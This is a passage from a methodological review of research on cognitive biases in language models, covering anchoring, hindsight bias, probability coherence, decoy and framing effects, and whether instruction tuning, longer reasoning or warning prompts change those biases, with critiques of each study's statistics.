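A confidence interval shows how much a result might change if the researcher repeated the study with new data. The usual formulas assume the observations are independent, but answers from a language model rarely are. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating repeated answers from one model like answers from separate people makes intervals too narrow. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing the sample size on units that are independent, such as distinct prompts.

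*The Bias is in the Details* tested each model for framing bias with 3,750 prompts, made from 30 templates with 125 versions each. If a model gave biased answers half the time and all 3,750 answers were independent, the 95% interval would be 50% plus or minus 1.6 points. If the model always answered the 125 versions of a template alike, there would in effect be only 30 observations, and the interval would be plus or minus 18 points. The actual margin is somewhere between these two. On this test, Qwen2.5 72B had a bias rate 3.2 points higher than Llama 3.1 70B's. That gap would be good evidence of a real difference if the answers were independent, but very weak evidence if there were in effect only 30 observations. Both models were tested on the same templates, so comparing them template by template could give a more precise estimate of the gap.

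*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) treats bias scores between −0.088 and 0.088 as indistinguishable from zero. The limit comes from comparing two groups of 1,000 answers:

1.96 × √(2/1,000) ≈ 0.088

This assumes the largest possible spread of scores, which makes the limit stricter than necessary, and full independence, which makes it too lenient. If n answers come in groups of c, and answers in the same group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth only about

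n / (1 + (c − 1)ρ)

independent answers. Malberg and colleagues' 1,000 tests per bias come in groups of five, one group per scenario. With a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth 333 independent ones, and the limit would rise to 0.15. Even that covers only the variation between scenarios, and no formula can show how the result would have changed with another pair of templates. Bao and Srikumar's 6,684 pairs of stories come from 115 templates, and they acknowledge that their effective sample is smaller than the raw count.

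### A sounder procedure

A better anchoring test could start with 100 scenarios, each from its own template. Combining three wordings, both orders of the options, and control and treatment versions would give 12 prompts per scenario. Sampling each prompt four times would produce 4,800 answers per model. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since Malberg and colleagues spent $793.55 on model services for their whole project.

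The analysis would first average the answers within each scenario into one signed shift, measured in percentage points so that a step counts the same everywhere on the scale. The interval would come from the spread of those 100 shifts, not from the 4,800 individual answers. The four samples of each prompt would show how noisy the model is. A program that picks options at random and one that always picks the first option should go through the same analysis, because if either gets a good score, that score is not evidence of good judgement. The report should also give the number of unusable answers for each version, because a trigger that causes refusals can shift the average without changing any choice.

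Another version of each scenario, with an added sentence that contains no anchor, would help. If that sentence changes the answers as much as the anchoring question does, the model is reacting to the extra text and not to the number.

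## Close studies of anchoring and probability judgement

A benchmark covering thirty biases can show that a model's estimates follow a number in the prompt, but rarely why. The model may treat the number as a hint, copy it, or shift its estimate towards it despite good reason to ignore it. Studies of a single effect can vary the conditions to distinguish some of these explanations.

Psychologists measure anchoring with the *anchoring index*, which Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman introduced in 1995:

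index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors make no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates move as far as the anchors do. In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated it. The median estimate was 25 for the anchor of 10 and 45 for the anchor of 65, so the index was (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) ≈ 0.36.

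### Hints from other forecasters

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o 62 questions from a game in which people predict everyday events. Each prompt contained a background fact, and some added a low or a high anchor. One question asked for the temperature in Ottawa on Sunday afternoon. The prompt gave last Sunday's temperature, 68°F, as the fact and a prediction of 60°F by "Tom" or 76°F by "Sally" as the anchor. On what appears to be this question, GPT-4's average answers were 12.69 degrees apart. Dividing by the 16-degree gap between the anchors gives an index of about 0.79 (using averages instead of medians).

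GPT-4's average index over the whole set was about 0.45, against 0.61 for people, but its results differed greatly between two types of question. In 42 questions, the anchors were facts, such as a share's lowest and highest price a week earlier. On these, GPT-4's answers moved by about 25% of the gap between the anchors, as calculated from the averages in Lou and Sun's tables. On the 12 questions whose anchors were predictions, its answers moved by about 88% of the gap. On two of those 12, the answers of both GPT-4 and GPT-4o differed by exactly as much as the anchors did, which suggests that the models copied the prediction.

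Lou and Sun tried four remedies on the 12 questions: reasoning step by step, stating general principles first, reflecting on the answer, and an instruction to ignore the hint. None clearly helped. Showing both predictions at once brought GPT-4's answers close to its unanchored ones on the eight questions where the predictions lay on either side of those answers, but averaging the two predictions would do the same. For example, the midpoint of 60 and 76 is 68, which was also GPT-4's unanchored answer. When both predictions were too high or both too low, GPT-4's answers stayed far from its unanchored ones.

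Most of these anchors were also worth using. Another person's forecast is evidence about the weather, and a model that knows nothing else about Sunday could reasonably adopt it. No category of question used an arbitrary number as the anchor. Eight questions included an irrelevant background fact, but their anchors were informative. In one, the model had to predict a post's upvotes, and the anchors were the lowest and highest counts from the last ten posts. The failed instruction to ignore the hint is better evidence of a fault, although the instruction described the hint as an expert's answer.

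### Slot machines and fjords

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), who are not the team behind *CogBias*, used less informative anchors in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. For 60 questions they followed the classic procedure, asking, for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords and then how many it has. For another 40 they put an irrelevant sentence before the question, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's weight in kilograms. They asked each question up to 100 times per condition.

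On the higher-or-lower questions, the average index ranged from 0.28 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for Llama 3.2 1B. GPT-4o scored 0.34, and human studies usually find 0.4 to 0.6. Huang and colleagues also counted the questions on which each model showed clear anchoring and concluded that reasoning models did best. But the margin is small, and the models differ in many ways besides reasoning. Of about 100 questions, Qwen3 in thinking mode showed anchoring on 22, DeepSeek-R1 on 25, and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, on 27.

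Prompting Llama 3.1 8B to set out a standard before answering lowered its share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 24.7%, but the same prompt left Qwen2.5 7B at about 40%. Giving Llama helpful background knowledge raised its share to 50.5%.

The slot-machine questions measure distraction by an irrelevant sentence rather than anchoring in the strict sense, because their absolute score ignores the direction in which an estimate moves. If a model's estimate of the pelican's weight consistently fell from 10 to 7 kilograms after it read the number 114, the question would count as anchored even though the estimate had moved away from 114.

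Confidence may explain some of the differences between models. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier experiments by Owusu and Feldman, in which models that were confident of a wrong answer could resist an anchor, while unsure models shifted towards it even when their initial answers were right. A model can therefore look less biased because it is more confident, whether or not it is more accurate.

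### Opening offers

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, studied bargaining between a seller model and a buyer model over 161 items from online advertisements. In one condition, they told the seller to open above its target price. This raised the agreed price by 26% of the gap between the two sides' target prices for GPT-4o, 29% for Qwen2.5, 38% for GPT-4 and 44% for Llama 3 (figures converted from the paper's utility scale). Warning the buyer about the tactic recovered only part of the buyer's loss. The reasoning models o1 and QwQ were less susceptible as buyers.

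An opening offer can raise the final price without distorting anyone's judgement of what the item is worth. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) found a strong correlation (0.716) between the opening and final prices when GPT-4 bargained with itself, and also found that both sides tended to split the difference between the last two offers. If the seller opens at S, the buyer replies with B, and each then keeps proposing the midpoint of the last two offers, the price approaches

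(S + 2B) / 3

With S = $90 and B = $30, the offers run $60, $45, $52.50 and so on, approaching $50. Raising the opening offer by $30 would raise the final price by $10, giving an index of one third, even if the buyer's estimate of the item's value stayed the same. A reasoning model that loses less may therefore just be better at bargaining, rather than less prone to anchoring.

The three studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Lou and Sun tested no reasoning models, and the "stronger" models they compared with GPT-3.5 were GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The most persistent effects they found came from predictions that a sensible forecaster might follow. Most of the anchors in the fjord and pelican questions deserved little weight. In the negotiations, the anchor changed how the two sides bargained.

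### The probabilities behind an answer

In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) computed the probability that a model would give each answer from 0% to 100%, rather than collecting answers. The average of these answers, weighted by probability, is the model's expected estimate, and the effect of an anchor is the change in that estimate. This method has no sampling noise. The prompts reused the wheel and its numbers but also asked about other groups of countries, such as those in Asia or the EU, and tried other pairs of anchors 55 points apart. The six models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, were all small and are now old. High anchors mostly raised the expected estimate, but the size of the effect varied a good deal between models.

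Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much the anchor contributed to the probability of each answer. The prompt had four parts: the scene, the comparison question, the request for an estimate, and the anchor number. The anchor's *Banzhaf value* is the average change it makes when added to each of the eight possible combinations of the other three:

β = (1/8) Σ [v(S with the anchor) − v(S)]

where S is a combination of the other parts and v is the logarithm of the answer's probability. The anchor's contribution did not always change in the same direction as the estimate. That may be partly because removing parts leaves broken text, such as a wheel that "landed on" nothing, and the models' reactions to such fragments count in the average. The method shows which parts of a prompt affect the output, not how the model computes it.

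### The same number from two sources

The most direct way to tell whether a model is taking a hint or being misled is to keep the number the same and change its source. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, did this with 50 factual questions. The anchors were 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. The prompt attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator in one condition and to a reliable reference source in the other. Moving towards the random number is a mistake, but a person would move towards a figure they had looked up, so a low anchoring score in the second condition could be a fault.

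Jhang calculated the index from the logarithms of the estimates and anchors, so that it measures proportional change, and asked for either a single estimate or five weighted ones. The average indices were:

| Model | Random number, one estimate | Random number, five estimates | Reliable source, one estimate | Reliable source, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
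| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | 0.34 | −0.37 | 0.60 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ignored the random number and moved their estimates nearly halfway towards the reliable one. A benchmark that did not state the number's source could have reported either result as the models' susceptibility to anchoring.

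The random number may have had no effect because the models had already learned the answers. In a preliminary set of ten questions, Sol could already give the correct answer 80% of the time and Sonnet 70%. But the same number did shift both models' estimates when it came from a reliable source, so prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation for them. It could be for Gemini with high reasoning, whose estimates shifted in neither case. The reliable source's number was always wrong, so following it made estimates less accurate. If the high and low anchors had equally strong effects, Sol's estimates after the high anchor were about 19% too high (1.5^0.43 ≈ 1.19).

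The results for the two open models are too noisy to interpret. Qwen3-8B has an index of 0.95 (95% interval −0.20 to 2.24), and GPT-OSS 120B has an index of 0.04 (95% interval −0.92 to 0.97).

The same pattern appeared with status-quo labels. Jhang described everyday decisions between two options and asked models how likely one was to be the better choice. Calling an option the status quo or the default, while stating that the label was random, shifted the answer by less than four points in every model. Advice from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances shifted it by 50 to 72 points. The models that Malberg and colleagues tested tended to avoid the option labelled as the status quo, but their benchmark did not separate the effect of the label from the effect of what it might imply.

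### Knowing how it turned out

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that one would have predicted it. Jhang tested it with 90 short situations, each with two possible outcomes. A model first estimated how likely each outcome was. In separate sessions it learned that one of them had happened and estimated how likely that outcome had seemed beforehand, with or without an instruction to set the outcome aside. In a further condition it learned the outcome and then simply received the original question again. The table gives the average change from the original estimate, and in the last column how far the answer to the repeated question fell short of 100%, all in percentage points:

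| Model | Change, told to set the outcome aside | Change, no such instruction | Shortfall when asked the original question again |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | 0.8 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | −1.9 | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | −4.0 | −3.1 | 24.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.0 | 49.6 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | 46.4 | 6.0 |

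With the instruction, no model showed hindsight bias on average, and most overcorrected slightly. Without it, three models raised their estimates by 46 points or more, but the last column suggests that this may reflect how they understood the question rather than a large hindsight bias. Sonnet and Gemini with high reasoning seem to treat any question about likelihood as one about the situation beforehand, so they give only about 75% to something they know has happened. Sol seems to treat it as a question about what happened, unless told otherwise. If so, each model makes only one of these two mistakes, and neither is much evidence of how well it can reconstruct an earlier judgement.

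### Asking for several estimates

Averaging two guesses from the same person can be more accurate than taking one, and Jhang tested whether this also works for models. In the five-estimate format, the model gives five answers with weights that add up to 1, and a program calculates the weighted average. In one question, the model had to estimate how likely it was that Tomasz, a keen hiker who records every bird he sees, drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Sol's single answer was 2%. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5% and averaged 1.925%. Averaging is useful when the errors in the estimates are independent, which is unlikely here because the model writes all five in one response and the later estimates can depend on the earlier ones.

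The format gave no general benefit. Jhang preregistered 45 tests, including tests of the biases themselves. Only one showed an effect clearly larger than the smallest he considered important, and that effect was harmful. GPT-OSS 120B's shortfall after learning an outcome grew by 10.7 points, while Sonnet's shrank by 4.2 points.

A follow-up with four other model set-ups, including an online version of Qwen3-8B, separated the request for several estimates from the request for weights. It used problems requiring Bayes' rule and problems in which the model combined the success rates of two groups, stated either as successes or as failures. Both kinds have exact answers. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

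| What the prompt asked for | Error, Bayes' rule | Error, combined rates | Gap between success and failure versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for several estimates nearly eliminated the framing effect in the last column but increased the errors on Bayes' rule. Asking for the arithmetic also nearly eliminated the framing effect, and it reduced those errors. Requesting weights made all three results worse. Averaging the same answers without their weights changed the results by less than 0.07 points, so the request must have changed the estimates themselves. Most of the improvement over single estimates on combined rates came from one model, Gemma 4 26B.

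### Do the probabilities add up?

A tester can also check a model's probabilities against each other. Two identities that they should satisfy are

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

The two equations detect different faults. If a model adds five percentage points to every probability, its answers still satisfy the second equation because the additions cancel, but its probabilities in the first equation add up to 110% instead of 100%.

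Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested models with identities of this kind, including pairs of complementary events. According to Jhang's summary, the models' judgements were incoherent, but less so in larger models. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, point out that the study's deviations from complementarity show size but not direction. Like absolute bias scores, such deviations grow with noise, so larger models may have done better partly because their answers were steadier.

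*OptimismBench* keeps the sign. It has 60 scenarios about matters such as exams, businesses and health, and asks for the probability of success and the probability of failure separately. Its score, called *skew*, is

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive skew as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. In the main test, 14 of 16 models had a positive skew, from 4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had a negative skew. On 15 control questions that stated the probability, every model repeated it and the skew was zero.

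The formula does not support that interpretation. It simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so swapping success and failure leaves it unchanged. A very optimistic model that gives every venture a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of failure scores zero. The paper's opening example, a start-up with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, scores −15, which counts as pessimism. The results do show that most models' estimates for the two outcomes add up to more than 100%, while those of the two Claude models add up to less. A tendency to give a high figure for whatever outcome the question names would produce a positive skew. The paper acknowledges this for GPT-5.4-mini, whose estimates of good and bad outcomes were both too high to be consistent with each other.

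Cho and Koshiyama also applied the formula to other ratings of the same scenarios, in a pilot with seven models. When models rated how significant the opportunities and the risks were, the skew was between +16 and +42. When they rated how strongly they recommended acting and not acting, it was between −13 and −69 for six of the seven. They conclude that the direction of the bias depends on the task. But the ratings for opportunities and risks need not add up to 100, because a risky venture with a large possible reward deserves a high rating on both.

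Five of the models took two further tests. They broke the conjunction rule in at most 10% of cases. In the other test, the evidence grew stronger over four levels and the probability should have moved steadily in one direction, but 27% to 47% of the results contained a reversal. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that training corrects simple rules more readily than consistent updating. The difference may also arise because the second test gives the models more chances to fail. If each step between levels has an independent 10% chance of going wrong, a sequence of three steps contains at least one reversal 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of the time.

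### Errors that depend on the format

In Jhang's conjunction test, the question format affected the results more than the models' general ability might suggest. The models read twenty new character sketches, each with a fitting detail and a less likely one, and estimated the probability of the less likely detail alone and of both details together. When they gave these estimates in separate sessions, two set-ups showed a clear conjunction fallacy. On average, GPT-OSS 120B rated the conjunction 9.6 points higher than the single detail, and Qwen3-8B rated it 13 points higher. The other four set-ups showed no fallacy on average. When all the statements appeared in one prompt, none of the six did. Seeing the statements together makes it easier to notice that a conjunction can't be more likely than either of its parts, but it also lets a model adjust one estimate to fit another.

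Many earlier tests asked for a choice between statements instead of numerical estimates. Neither Jhang nor Cho and Koshiyama tested the same models on the same conjunctions in both formats, so we can't tell from their low error rates whether newer models have improved or estimates are an easier format. Jhang cites a comparison by Imannezhad and colleagues (2026) that used numerical judgements for both people and a model. GPT-5 violated the conjunction rule in 18.8% of its judgements, and people violated it in 58.5% of theirs.

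People usually do better on base-rate problems when the numbers are counts ("90 out of 10,000") instead of percentages. In his main test, Jhang gave models 20 new scenarios with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. Their average error was at most 0.02 points in either form, so counts had no room to improve their answers. Even Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, applied Bayes' rule almost perfectly.

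In the follow-up tests, changing the answer scale from the usual 0 to 100 to 0 to 13 raised the average error on Bayesian problems by 6.8 points when the problem used percentages and by 8.2 when it used counts. The errors grew even though the smaller scale nearly stopped models from repeating a number from the problem.

Qwen3-8B also did far worse when Jhang embedded the figures in a story and asked for a single estimate from 0 to 100, with an average error of 37.3 points. Besides the stories, this experiment used a different interface and answer format, and it had only eight problems. But a tester who had seen only the plainly stated problems would have concluded that the model does not neglect base rates.

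## Experiments on training, reasoning time and internal activity

Changing a prompt can show when a model makes an error. To find out where the error comes from, or how to remove it, researchers have also trained models differently, let them reason for longer and altered their internal activity while they answer.

### Before and after instruction tuning

In *Instructed to Bias* (2023), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues compared base models with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions. They tested three biases, each with a control set and a treatment set of questions.

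The first was the *decoy effect*, in which adding an option that nobody should want changes the choice between the others. In the control version, a model chooses between a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 and a $350 phone with a rating of 60. The treatment version adds a third phone that is clearly worse than the $350 one but not clearly worse than the $130 one. This tends to make the $350 phone, called the "target", more appealing to people.

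The certainty effect test resembles the one Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3. The model chooses between a chance of winning $4,000 and a chance of winning $3,000, and the $3,000 is certain only in the treatment version. In the belief bias test, the model judges whether arguments are valid. Some arguments are about real things, such as diamonds, and others use invented words, as in "All zint are thade".

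The score is the share of treatment answers that pick the target minus the share of control answers that do. For belief bias, the target is the correct answer, and the treatment arguments are ones in which common sense happens to point to it. The scores were:

| Model | Decoy, dearer target | Decoy, cheaper target | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
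|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci (base) | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| davinci-002 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| davinci-003 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

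Itzhak and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning introduces biases or amplifies existing ones. Most scores did rise, but many of the base models' scores are what a model would get if it could not follow the questions. The base version of GPT-3 almost always picked the last option in the decoy test. Since the researchers used every order of the options, a model with that habit picks the target in half of the two-option questions and a third of the three-option ones. Its score is

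1/3 − 1/2 ≈ −0.17

which is close to GPT-3's −0.15 and −0.17. On the other two tests, such a habit gives a score of about zero, as GPT-3 also got. Like the smallest models in Hagendorff and colleagues' study, these base models may have understood too little of the questions to be misled by them.

One result suggests that a base model can have a bias that did not show up in the main test. When the researchers put a few unrelated questions and answers before each problem to show the format, base Mistral's score for the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, close to the tuned version's 0.29. The other base models' scores stayed low. Adding just one such example lowered davinci-003's score from 0.67 to 0.43, so the size of the effect depends considerably on the prompt.

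Another weakness of the belief-bias scores is that they compare arguments about real things with arguments in invented words, so a model that handles familiar words better would get a positive score even if its beliefs never overrode its logic. The scores leave out arguments in which common sense points to the wrong answer, which would provide a stricter test.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

If instruction tuning makes biases visible, the tuning data might determine which ones appear, or the biases might already be latent in the base model. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, a 2025 follow-up by three of the same four researchers, tested these possibilities by *cross-tuning*. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two instruction datasets that developers had used to tune them, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each model on each dataset three times, changing only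 the random seed, which affects things like the order of the training examples. They tested the resulting twelve models for 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark.

The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a list of numbers and measured the distances between these lists. If the base model or the tuning data determines the biases, models that share it should be closer to each other than to the rest. The base model mattered more. The average distance was 1.183 between models with the same base and 1.327 between models with different bases, compared with 1.235 for the same tuning data and 1.282 for different tuning data.

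The paper concludes that pretraining is the main source of the biases. Pretraining does seem to matter more than the instruction data, but neither explains much of the pattern. Two models with the same base were 89% as far apart as two with different bases. The *silhouette score* is near 1 for tight, separate groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. It was 0.104 when the researchers grouped the models by base and 0.028 when they grouped them by tuning data. The base models also differ in architecture and size, so the experiment can't show that the pretraining text is responsible.

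Much of the remaining variation came from the random seed. Three OLMo models trained from the same base model on the same data, but with different seeds, scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias. The three T5 models scored 0.34, −0.37 and −0.51 for the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what one owns. Accuracy on a general knowledge test hardly changed between seeds, so checking accuracy alone would not reveal these differences. The researchers recommend averaging scores over seeds, but the averages correlated only moderately with the scores of the original developers' models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

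The clearest evidence for the paper's conclusion comes from the belief-bias test with valid arguments. All six models based on OLMo had negative scores (−0.06 to −0.31) and all six based on T5 had positive ones (0.06 to 0.11), whichever dataset they were trained on. Instruction tuning by OLMo's developers had already lowered its score on this test from 0.04 to −0.32 and its score for the certainty effect from 0.00 to −0.13. These negative scores also limit the conclusion of the 2023 study, because they show that tuning does not always make a model's errors more human-like.

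To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a relatively small set of added numbers instead of the whole network. This could have favoured the base model. But they found the same pattern in six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully tuned, so LoRA is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Thinking for longer

Psychologists often attribute human biases to fast, intuitive judgement, which slower deliberation can correct. If a language model's reasoning text works like deliberation, more of it should reduce bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* tested this prediction in October 2026 on 30 of Malberg and colleagues' paired tests, five for each of six biases.

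The study compared a reasoning model with a matched non-reasoning one in each of four families: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen3. For Claude and GPT-5.1, the pair was the same model with reasoning on and off. DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 always reason, so the study compared them with DeepSeek-V3 and a non-reasoning Qwen3. The author requested limits of up to 8,192 reasoning tokens and asked every question ten times at temperature 1.

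The requested limit had little to do with how much the models reasoned. Their average numbers of reasoning tokens were:

| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None allowed | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 tokens | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 tokens | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 tokens | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

The service that passed on the requests converted each limit for GPT-5.1 into the same general effort setting. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the 1,024-token limit. The author therefore analysed the tokens the models used rather than the requested limits, which would have suggested an eightfold increase in reasoning that did not happen.

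The bias score was the average shift between the two versions of a question, as a fraction of the length of the answer scale. Unlike Malberg and colleagues' formula, this gives a one-step shift the same weight everywhere on the scale. The reasoning models' absolute scores, which ignore the direction of the shift, were slightly higher than their partners' in all four families, by 0.015 to 0.056. The average difference was 0.031, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.074, so it could easily be due to chance. No model's absolute score reliably fell as it reasoned more. GPT-5.1's rose slightly, but its reasoning ranged only from about 0 to 225 tokens, so that result mostly reflects the difference between some reasoning and none.

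The interval excludes a large benefit from reasoning, although a study of 30 items could miss a small one. The non-reasoning models in the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families scored about 0.26 on average, and the interval excludes a reduction of more than 0.01. This result applies only to tests like these, since reasoning could help with other biases or with other tests of the same ones. The calculation also treats the 30 items as independent, although they come from six pairs of templates, one for each bias. One of the six is the flawed test of loss aversion, where a larger shift need not mean a worse decision.

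The paper's other main finding is that most of the biases ran in the opposite direction from those of humans. Anchoring was positive (0.163), but the averages were negative for loss aversion (−0.586), framing (−0.336), confirmation bias (−0.139), escalation of commitment (−0.070) and availability (−0.035). With five items per bias, only the results for anchoring and framing were statistically reliable. Malberg and colleagues had found positive averages for framing (0.41) and loss aversion (0.33) in older models, and the author suggests that training on human preferences may have pushed newer models past neutral and into the opposite bias.

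A simpler explanation may be a sign error. In Malberg and colleagues' formula, the factor k multiplies the control answer minus the treatment answer. The newer paper takes k from their benchmark, but its formula multiplies k by the treatment answer minus the control answer. Unless the author also reversed k, the signs will be reversed, and framing and loss aversion would actually be in the human direction. Anchoring could be an exception because Malberg and colleagues score some tests by each answer's distance from a reference value. If they do this for anchoring, with the anchor as the reference, then k is positive, and the new formula correctly gives a positive score when a high anchor raises the answer. The author has released the code and data, so other researchers can check this. Such a mistake would not affect the comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models, because it uses absolute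 scores.

The study also tested a simple remedy for anchoring, an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five items, but the average drop was only 0.015, about a tenth of the effect, and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

### When reasoning models do better

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found a much larger difference between reasoning and conversational models. They gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles, varying the order of the options and whether the amounts were gains or losses. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose almost like a program that maximises the expected payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1, compared with below 0.5 for conversational models from the same companies. The order of the options and the gain or loss wording had almost no effect on the reasoning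 models, while the conversational models were more sensitive to that wording than people were.

Ge and colleagues attribute the difference to training in mathematical reasoning. In pairs of open models, such as Qwen2.5-7B and its mathematical version, the one trained for mathematics was consistently closer to the payoff-maximising program. Comparing models within a pair holds more constant than comparing models from different companies. But models trained for mathematics also tend to work through a problem before answering, so these comparisons can't fully separate the effect of the training from the effect of that reasoning.

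The two studies may disagree because they used different kinds of problems. A model can calculate the expected value of a gamble, and once it has done so, the order and wording no longer matter. Choosing a promotion budget as a manager involves no comparable calculation, so a model can reason at length without finding anything to correct its first answer. Jhang's results fit this explanation, since asking for step-by-step arithmetic nearly eliminated the framing effect in problems with an exact answer. Ge and colleagues' evidence is also narrow, because all their questions came from three pairs of gambles.

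When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs, all the models they compared from the leading companies moved away from maximising the expected payoff. The change was moderate for reasoning models and large for conversational ones.

### Warning a model about a bias

The easiest remedy to try is adding a sentence to the prompt. Sumita and colleagues tested three such additions when asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge which of two texts was better. The first was a warning, such as "Please answer the following question while being aware of order bias." The second told the model to answer as it believed most people would. The third asked for reasons. The experiment did not test whether the models could review and correct an answer they had already given.

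The bias affected most was the *bandwagon effect*, the tendency to follow the majority. Models were told in one trial that 80% of people preferred one of the texts, and in a second trial that 80% preferred the other. The table shows how often a model went along with the claim both times. Random choices would give 25%.

| Added instruction | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 21.4% |
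| Give reasons | 36.8% | 16.5% |
| Warning about the bias | 26.0% | 14.2% |
| Answer as most people would | 95.5% | 25.5% |

The warning halved GPT-3.5's rate and cut GPT-4's by a third. It may have worked partly by giving the models information. The opinion of 80% of readers is normally some evidence of quality, but a warning about the bandwagon effect implies that it should not count here. In the last row, GPT-3.5 had just read what most people thought and was instructed to answer as they would, so its 95.5% is not really a failure either.

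The warning made almost no difference to order bias. GPT-3.5 chose by position in 24.2% of pairs without the warning and 23.6% with it, while GPT-4 did so in 15.2% without it and 15.3% with it. The paper's discussion nevertheless lists order bias among the biases that the warning reduced in GPT-3.5. Users also need to know in advance which bias to warn about.

The large improvement in position independence that Huang and colleagues reported in *CogBias* came from a test in which they also shuffled the options. When they told models comparing two texts that the order was random and irrelevant, but didn't change how they presented the texts, position independence fell by 0.9 points. Together with Sumita and colleagues' result, this suggests that shuffling produced most of the improvement.

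Huang and colleagues told models doing judgement tasks to think carefully and consider only objective facts and expected outcomes. With this instruction, the models' accuracy fell by 4.4 points on average. It rose from 17.7% to 24.3% for framing, but fell from 42.8% to 21.8% for hyperbolic discounting, an excessive preference for immediate rewards.

The fall in accuracy is hard to interpret because "accuracy" here means giving the same answer as in the control version, which lacks the trigger. An instruction to consider expected outcomes may change a model's answer to any question about rewards, with or without a trigger. If the control answers came from prompts without the instruction, a model that became more patient in general would count as less accurate. To show that the instruction backfired, the researchers would need to add it to both versions and see whether the gap between the answers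 grew.

### What a probe detects

Huang and colleagues also looked for biases inside two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Each model processes text in 80 successive layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as its input. If h is the list of activations and w a list of weights that the probe learns from examples, it computes

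p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·h))

and assigns the prompt to one class if p is above one half and to the other if it is below. High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes the two classes. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, or what the information is about.

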